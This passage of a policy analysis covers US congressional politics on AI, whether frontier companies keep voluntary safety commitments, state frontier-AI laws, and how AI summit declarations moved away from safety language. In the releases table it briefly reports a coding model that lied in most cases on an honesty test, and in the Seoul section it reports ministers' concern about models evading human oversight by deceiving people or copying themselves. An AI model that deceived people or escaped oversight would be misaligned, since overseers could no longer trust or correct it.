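A large majority of Americans favour some kind of AI regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. In the same poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

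"Guardrails" are easy to support because the word implies no drawbacks and could mean either a warning label or a ban. In September, Reuters/Ipsos asked a harder question, about slowing AI development, and a much smaller majority was in favour. Neither result measures support for a treaty or for a deal that requires trusting China, and a senator could satisfy most of these voters with a domestic law.

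The elections did not give Congress a clear mandate on AI either. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, told CNN that AI had been a major campaign issue all over the country. But Stanton and Bickerton attribute the Republican losses to Trump's unpopularity and to anger over fuel prices and the cost of living.

AI companies and their investors have spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour light regulation and opposes some who do not. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect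 AI spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed spending in the midterms.

Money on this scale can make members of Congress hesitate to sponsor a bill, especially if they fear a primary challenge. It is harder to show that the money has changed votes on AI safety, because Congress has held so few. The stalled Senate talks suggest that companies also have influence without spending on elections, since negotiators want to know whether a bill will work and whether the companies it targets will oppose it.

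Congress could affect international cooperation through the budget even if it passed no frontier AI law. CAISI has no statute of its own and depends on annual funding. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for it under its earlier name. Members could increase that sum, require CAISI to keep working with foreign testing institutes, or forbid it to spend money on talks with China. Congress often puts such conditions in large spending bills that a president is reluctant to veto. A law like the SAFE AI Act would go further by giving CAISI duties that a Commerce Secretary could not drop at will.

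### A president who asked

Congress is arguably the main obstacle to a binding agreement. By December 2026 it had not passed a general safety law for frontier models, even though the heads of the leading companies had asked for a slower pace and most voters were worried. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence in Washington". A treaty would need more votes than the domestic bills that stalled, and the Senate has not approved a nuclear arms treaty since New START.

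Distrust of China would make it harder to win support in Congress. In early December members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that may have reached China through another company. Senators who believe that China evades American export controls will want strong evidence that it would keep to a training cap.

Congress may instead have failed to act because the president has not wanted it to. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. Several Republicans had gone further than Trump in supporting regulation. Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before deployment. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Richard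 Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. If Trump asked for a law to carry out an agreement with Xi, it would probably not be difficult to find four to six Republican senators to support it.

Past Senate votes also support this reading. In 1988, as in 2027, a Republican president faced Democratic majorities in both houses. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously that March, and two months later it approved a treaty with the Soviet Union on medium-range nuclear missiles by 93 to 5. The two treaties the Senate rejected in 1999 and 2012 came from Democratic presidents and failed because of Republican votes. Republicans are more willing to trust an agreement with a rival when their own president has negotiated it.

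The comparison with 1988 is limited because Reagan's missile treaty came with detailed inspections, which nobody has yet tried for AI, and because Democrats and Republicans were less hostile to each other then. Some Democrats might refuse to give Trump a diplomatic success, or reject his agreement as too weak. Still, if a president wants an agreement, an ordinary majority in both houses looks achievable, and 60 Senate votes look plausible. Getting 67 would probably require convincing verification and the support of the main AI companies.

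For the rest of Trump's term, the president is the larger obstacle. Congress cannot itself negotiate with China, and it would need two-thirds of both houses to impose rules that he vetoed. A Democratic president who took office in 2029 might want an agreement but have too few Republican votes in the Senate for a treaty. That president would have good reason to ask for a congressional-executive agreement instead.

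## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Until Congress passes a law, limits on American frontier models depend largely on the companies' voluntary promises. The leading companies have usually published what they promised to publish, but several have weakened promises that could block a product launch. In many other cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

### Scores on the White House promises

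*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year late. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if documents it had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

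The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, had the six highest scores. The companies that matter most to an international agreement therefore scored above average.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. At least ten scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper scores Palantir inconsistently, and the average rises to 23% if Palantir gets full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

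A company can score zero without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. High scores can also mislead. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because the half of the companies that made no audio or image models got credit anyway. The scores also cannot show that the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they might have done so without a promise because customers would have wanted that information.

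### Who published a safety framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that ten of the original 16 signatories had done so by March 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

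Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but two Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, did not. This brought the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared in November 2025. Among the American signatories, only IBM and Inflection had not published a full framework, and neither builds leading models.

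Some of the published frameworks lacked detail. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise, and it gave no company a grade above B-. xAI's draft was mostly placeholders. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. xAI published the framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

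*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore promise far more by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

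The frameworks' main weakness is vagueness. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so a company can skip those steps without clearly breaking its commitment. None clearly defines how much risk is acceptable in terms an outsider could check.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies' practices as well as their policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI an F. The institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral, which also received an F, replied that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.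 The letter grades depend heavily on the reviewers' standards. The index also found that companies have retreated from specific pledges, which is easier to check because the old and new policies are public.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February.

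Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic also thought that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, so a law was unlikely to hold its competitors to the same standard soon.

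Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also sets public safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and grades its own progress on them. Outside experts must review the risk reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic said its models did not yet require this.

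Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Whether it did depends on which commitment they mean. Anthropic had always said that its own policy could change, and it published its reasons for changing it, as the Seoul commitments require. But at Seoul it promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds. The new policy has no unconditional commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

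A reasonable argument for the change is that when a test result could stop a company's business, the people who interpret the test have a strong reason to find the model safe. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Giving the decision to someone outside the company would address this conflict of interest without removing the pause.

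The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's latest framework lets the company justify a release by comparing its model's added risk with the risk from competitors' models. If every company did this, each could lower its standards because another had.

### Changes that companies do not announce

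Anthropic explained its decision at length, but companies often disclose less when they revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of cases, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed, and in 30% it did not mention the change even in general terms.

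Companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Some changes, however, are clear from the wording alone. xAI's February 2025 draft said the company "would" do certain things, but by August the framework often said that it "may".

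### Releases that critics say broke the rules

A framework matters most when it might hold back a model that a company wants to release. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes three later disputes.

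| Release | Complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | It lied in 71.9% of cases on a test for which xAI had just set a limit of 50% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | OpenAI rated its hacking abilities "high" but did not clearly apply the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that this rating required | The rule was ambiguous and covered only models that could also work alone for long periods |
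| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) | Its score on a reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new risk evaluation | Earlier tests still applied, and further checks had confirmed that it was safe |

All three companies argued that their promises did not cover the releases. xAI's argument is the weakest, because a coding agent often works with little supervision, so its honesty arguably matters more than a chatbot's. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to test whether a model could work alone for long periods, so under its own reading of the rule, it could not reliably know when it had to comply. Google's case was less serious. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card a week later, which suggests that users had spent that week using a new model without one.

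Nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle any of these disputes before the release. An international agreement that relied on company frameworks would have the same problem unless it named someone to interpret them.

### What the law can enforce

Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. If a company falsely told customers that it tested every model for biological dangers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could bring a case. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

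This law works best against false statements about what a company is already doing. It would be less useful against a company that openly withdrew a promise, as Anthropic did, or that had promised only to "consider" a pause. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. Stan reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies.

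A government contract can make a company's promise a condition of payment. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, which the Justice Department has used against contractors that misstated their cybersecurity. An agency could also refuse to buy a model until it had seen an outside safety audit. But the government can also use its buying power to press a company to loosen its limits on how its model is used. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract because it refused, according to the Future of Life Institute.

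State laws are the most direct backstop. All three in the table require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

| Law | Takes effect | Other main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Follow the framework; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it uses outside evaluators |
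| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Mandatory every year from 2028 |

CSIS notes that legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but then removed the requirement from their bills. Illinois kept it, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

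California's law can make it illegal for a company to break voluntary commitments that it has written into its own published framework. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of every change, because a company can justify a revision without saying which promises it dropped.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. Gallagher finds it much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary policy, so it could drop its commitment to pause two months later without violating the compliance framework.

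The fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine. But it is still unclear what would violate a vaguely worded framework, and Congress could still override the state laws.

### Competition and reputation

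Critics of voluntary commitments expect competition to gradually weaken them. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors funding multibillion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Supporters reply that a company with a bad safety record will lose customers, staff and the trust of regulators.

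Both explanations fit part of the record. If competition erodes promises, the ones that most disadvantage a company against its rivals should weaken first, and they did. Four leading companies retreated from their pledges to pause, often citing competitors. If reputation sustains promises, companies should keep the publicly visible ones more reliably. The large American developers all published frameworks, and they scored well on public reporting in the study by Wang and colleagues. That study is only limited evidence for the reputation explanation, because it counted only what companies disclosed.

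Concern for their reputation has probably had some influence on the companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy in 2023. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was affecting discussions inside the companies. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. Tegmark has an interest in believing that the index matters, but Meta did publish a more detailed framework and rise from sixth place to fourth in the index.

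Companies have also taken some costly steps. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, when its policy called for them, and restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026. Each step affected particular models, and the companies could keep selling others. Stopping all frontier development until safeguards were ready would cost far more, and no leading company has done that for long.

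Customers alone are unlikely to put enough pressure on companies to keep their commitments. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it leaks the bank's data or gives its clients bad advice. If the same model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be customers of the company that made it.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier would predict this condition. It suggests that foreign governments can expect large American companies to publish safety information, but not to hold back a valuable model while a rival continues.

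### What the new deadlines could show

The September accord's first deadlines, on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, will soon provide more evidence of whether companies keep their commitments. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting which set them "adds heft to the agreement", although the accord is still nonbinding. The companies could easily meet most of the deadlines, so missing them would be more informative than meeting them.

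Hiring an auditor would be a bigger change for some companies than for others. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had mentioned using outside experts but had not committed to an independent audit. xAI also missed its own deadline in 2025.

Even if every company complied, it would be hard to tell whether the accord was the reason, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect the day after the first deadline. A company that hires an auditor in December may be preparing for the audits that Illinois will require in 2028. There would be stronger evidence of the accord's influence if companies went beyond those laws, for example by publishing their internal standards and the scope of the auditor's contract. The best evidence would come later, if an auditor found a serious problem shortly before a launch and the company delayed it to fix the problem.

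To find such a problem, an auditor would need to see much more than the published framework:

- every version of the company's safety standards, with dates, to check whether it relaxed a rule just before a release
- complete results of tests for dangerous abilities, including tests of models that only employees use
- records of who approved each release, what evidence they had and who objected
- logs of incidents during training and testing, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion
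- the models themselves, so that the auditor can repeat important tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside assessment of both safety and security practices. Security is where an auditor could add most to what the public already knows, because a company can show its defences to an auditor in confidence without revealing them to hackers.

Giving auditors access is of little use if their task is too narrow. Anthropic's earlier policy limited outside compliance reviews to procedure, excluding "substantive outcomes". Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards for company accounts. Under the accord, each AI company writes its own standards.

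The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI, could develop common standards, but companies and foreign governments would have to trust its independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The White House also backed the accord, so it has a political interest in the audits going well.

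## How US decisions changed the AI summits

Governments have also weakened their promises. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the fourth, in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". President Trump took office about halfway between the two summits, and drafts and signature lists suggest that his administration was partly responsible for the change. But the hosts had begun to widen the agenda while Biden was still president.

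Every summit declaration so far has been a political commitment. The table shows who endorsed each one.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
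| Paris statement, February 2025 | 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at Bletchley Park, and the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments at the summit were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and losing control of systems whose aims did not match human intentions.

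In the Bletchley text, governments also called for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, help for developing countries and "bridging the digital divide". They promised little beyond studying the risks together and writing national policies that could differ by country.

On the second day, ten of the countries and the EU went further by joining leading AI companies in a statement on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States but not China among these countries. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

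The main American contribution in Seoul was a plan for a network of the new government testing institutes. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it during the summit, and the leaders endorsed the idea in an annex to their declaration. The network began work that November, with the United States as a founding member.

Ministers in Seoul described severe risks in more detail than governments have at any other summit. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining chemical or biological weapons, or "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, much as companies promised to do at the same summit, and hoped to have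 proposals ready before the next summit in France.

But safety had become one of three themes. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own chapter. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, presented innovation and inclusivity as priorities for the French meeting, which the leaders were already calling the "AI Action Summit". This happened with the Biden administration's agreement, eight months before Trump returned to office.

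### Two refusals in Paris

France chaired the Paris summit with India. The summit's statement was almost finished before delegates arrived. All EU member states had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the opening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that the EU circulated the next day, differs greatly from the Seoul texts. Its priorities are access to AI, openness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, the environment and international coordination. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The statement omits weapons, loss of control and the thresholds that ministers had hoped to define by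 then. The participants praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but added no safety work of comparable ambition.

Vice President Vance led the American delegation and attacked excessive regulation in his speech. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit declaration. Neither government immediately explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). According to a later news agency report carried by eNCA (2026), the United States declined on the grounds that regulation could hold back innovation.

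That reason fits Vance's speech better than it fits the statement, which would not have regulated anyone. The statement did contain other things that the new administration opposed. It supported a UN dialogue on AI governance, which the administration later attacked, and it listed gender equality and sustainable development among the questions that governance should cover. Trump had ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement three weeks earlier. These passages plausibly contributed to the refusal, but the stated reason was about regulation in general.

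A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. By that account, Britain wanted a stronger text, while the United States wanted less international regulation. Britain's stated objection was at least consistent with its record, since it had started the summit series with a warning about catastrophic harm.

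Britain's objection to the Paris declaration looks less convincing after New Delhi, where a year later it endorsed a declaration that does not mention governance and has only a short passage on security. Britain sided with the United States both times, refusing to sign in Paris and signing in India. It may also have wanted to stay close to the United States, or it may have come to expect less from the summits, but two decisions are too few to tell.

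Despite the refusals, the statement drew 64 signatories, including China, Australia, Singapore and the Vatican, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Several close American allies therefore signed a text that the United States had rejected.

### The safety report loses its American member

The scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments requested at Bletchley did keep its focus on severe risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work. Independent experts write the report, and a panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts.

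The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Saif M. Khan of the US Commerce Department as the American member of its panel, alongside nominees from 29 other countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024, so the American support dates from the Biden administration, although the report came out shortly after Trump took office.

The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It lists nominees from the same 29 other countries, including China, but none from the United States, the only country to leave. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision.

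The content of the International AI Safety Report is unlikely to be why the United States did not back the 2026 edition. Both editions state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it, so supporting it did not mean agreeing with it. The report also makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition is narrower than the first because it drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright to concentrate on dangers from the most advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Trump administration's own AI Action Plan had raised cyberattacks and biological weapons as security concerns.

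A general retreat from international bodies explains the decision better. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still gave the panel's membership as 30 countries. If that count was current, the United States left within about three months of the update, and Trump signed his order to withdraw from 66 international bodies during that time. The order does not mention the report, so only the timing connects the two.

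The practical loss was small, because researchers from Stanford, MIT and RAND still took part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft. But since no American official is associated with the report, a president can now dismiss its findings more easily, and negotiators from other countries will find it harder to use as common ground with Washington.

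### What New Delhi kept and left out

The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists it among 92 endorsers, along with the UK, China, Russia and Iran.

Kratsios led the delegation, which also included Helberg from the State Department, William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department and Ambassador Sergio Gor, according to The Tribune's *US says India central to AI sovereignty vision*. It came largely to promote American technology. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, lists an expanded export programme, a "Tech Corps" to help other countries adopt AI and a $200 million package for the Indo-Pacific. India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. In a separate declaration, the two countries promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to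 entrepreneurship and innovation".

The summit declaration suited that programme. It covers cheaper access to computing, skills, science, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "governance" or "inclusive". The word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris text and never in the Bletchley one.

The governments also agreed to respect "national sovereignty", a phrase consistent with Kratsios's speech. Brookings sees the US endorsement as a sign that the US may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

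Phrases from the four summits show how far the language moved.

| Summit | On danger | On benefits and access |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "bridging the digital divide" |
| Seoul, 2024 | "capabilities that could pose severe risks" | "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably" |
| Paris, 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" |
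| New Delhi, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |

The right-hand column hardly changes. Governments wanted to share the benefits of AI from the beginning, but the language in the middle column disappeared over the four summits. One sentence from Bletchley seems to have survived in a weaker form. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

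DGA Group reports that people still discussed severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control a good deal at side events, but rarely in the main public sessions. Investment got more attention. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively for computing and energy. Leading AI companies also made new promises, but these were to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to test models in more languages.

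Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the summit's commitments "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn (2026). He thought it mattered most that there were any commitments at all.

### Who softened the Delhi text

DGA Group writes that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but it does not name a country. It gives two examples. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made "inclusivity" a central theme of his address, but the word is not in the declaration. A proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations.

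The section headings contain a further clue. India prepared the summit through seven working groups, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists. Five of their names survive almost unchanged as headings in the declaration. The two others are different:

- The group on "safe and trusted AI" became a section called "Secure and Trusted AI".
- The group on "inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment".

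The Trump administration had been removing both of the missing words at home. According to the German Marshall Fund, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told partner scientists in March 2025 to take "AI safety" and "AI fairness" out of the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute. The administration had also ended federal diversity and inclusion programmes. It would be an unlikely coincidence for the drafters to change exactly these two words.

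India seems to have had no objection to the words "safety" and "security". Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 safety report, which came out about two weeks before the summit. He called safety and security "critical priorities", linked AI safety to inclusion, and singled out thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities as practical approaches. The declaration his government was preparing at the same time included none of these points.

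Other governments also had reasons to want changes. According to DGA Group, the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's projects because it thought they duplicated UN work. That might explain why the governments only "take note" of several of them, but not why "safe" became "secure". Britain is more likely to have wanted that change, since it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. However, it had no known objection to the word "inclusion".

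The substance of the declaration was settled before the delegations met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft from 10 February that already contains both changed headings. Its main text differs from the final version only in small corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation. Kratsios therefore did not obtain these changes at the summit, and if Washington asked for them, it did so earlier and in private. India later delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect more signatures, but did not change the substance to get them.

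It is also possible that the United States never asked for changes to the text. After the Paris summit, any host that wanted an American signature knew which words to avoid. India had good reasons to want one, since it was seeking American investment and negotiating its own AI declaration with the United States. If India avoided those words without being asked, there would be no request on record, and even a complete set of drafts might not show whether the United States had influenced the text.

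### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that advocates want the Geneva summit to change course, after critics said companies dominated the Delhi meeting and civil society was shut out. Meeting this demand for broader representation would not by itself bring severe risks back onto the agenda.

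The Swiss hosts have to choose between writing the text they want and accepting that Washington may stay out, as Paris did, and writing one that Washington will sign, as New Delhi did. Since February, the Hugging Face intrusion and the companies' calls for a slower pace have made frontier risks harder for the administration to ignore. Trump and Xi have also agreed to talk about AI incidents. The United States might therefore accept a sentence on severe risks more easily in 2027 than in 2026, provided that the declaration remained voluntary and created no international body. Governments that do not want to wait have other options, such as the Paris Call of November 2026, a separate declaration on AI safety and security.

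### Testing the case against Washington

Governments wrote about catastrophic and severe risks at both summits held under Biden, and at neither of the two held under Trump. The timing suggests that the change of president led to the change in language, but each summit also had a different host and different participants, which could also explain it. The drafts and signatures help to separate these possible causes.

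The host countries widened the agenda. The Bletchley text already included access and development, and by the Seoul summit inclusivity and innovation had the same standing as safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a conversation that broadened with each summit up to New Delhi. By its count, participation also grew, from fewer than 30 countries in 2023 to more than 100 in 2025. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer, and their pressing question is whether they can afford to use AI at all. India, the first host from the Global South, would probably have made that question central whoever was president of the United States.

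Wider participation does not explain why severe risks were left out, though. The 2023 Bletchley declaration covered both access to AI and its dangers. China signed it even though it included the word "catastrophic", so there is little sign that China required the omission. China did stay out of the more detailed Seoul texts, which suggests that detail may reduce the number of signatories, but Bletchley's one sentence about serious harm had not kept any country from signing.

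France was mostly responsible for leaving severe risks out of the Paris text. Trump had been in office for 18 days when the EU circulated the nearly final version, and the summit's name and direction predated his presidency. The text also kept the kind of language that an American veto would have removed, including "inclusive", "sustainable", "gender equality" and a UN dialogue on governance. A host writing for Trump would hardly have put "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the title, though France may have hoped that leaving out severe risks would please the new administration. Trump is not mainly responsible for the missing thresholds either, because Biden was president for eight of the just under nine months that ministers had to produce proposals.

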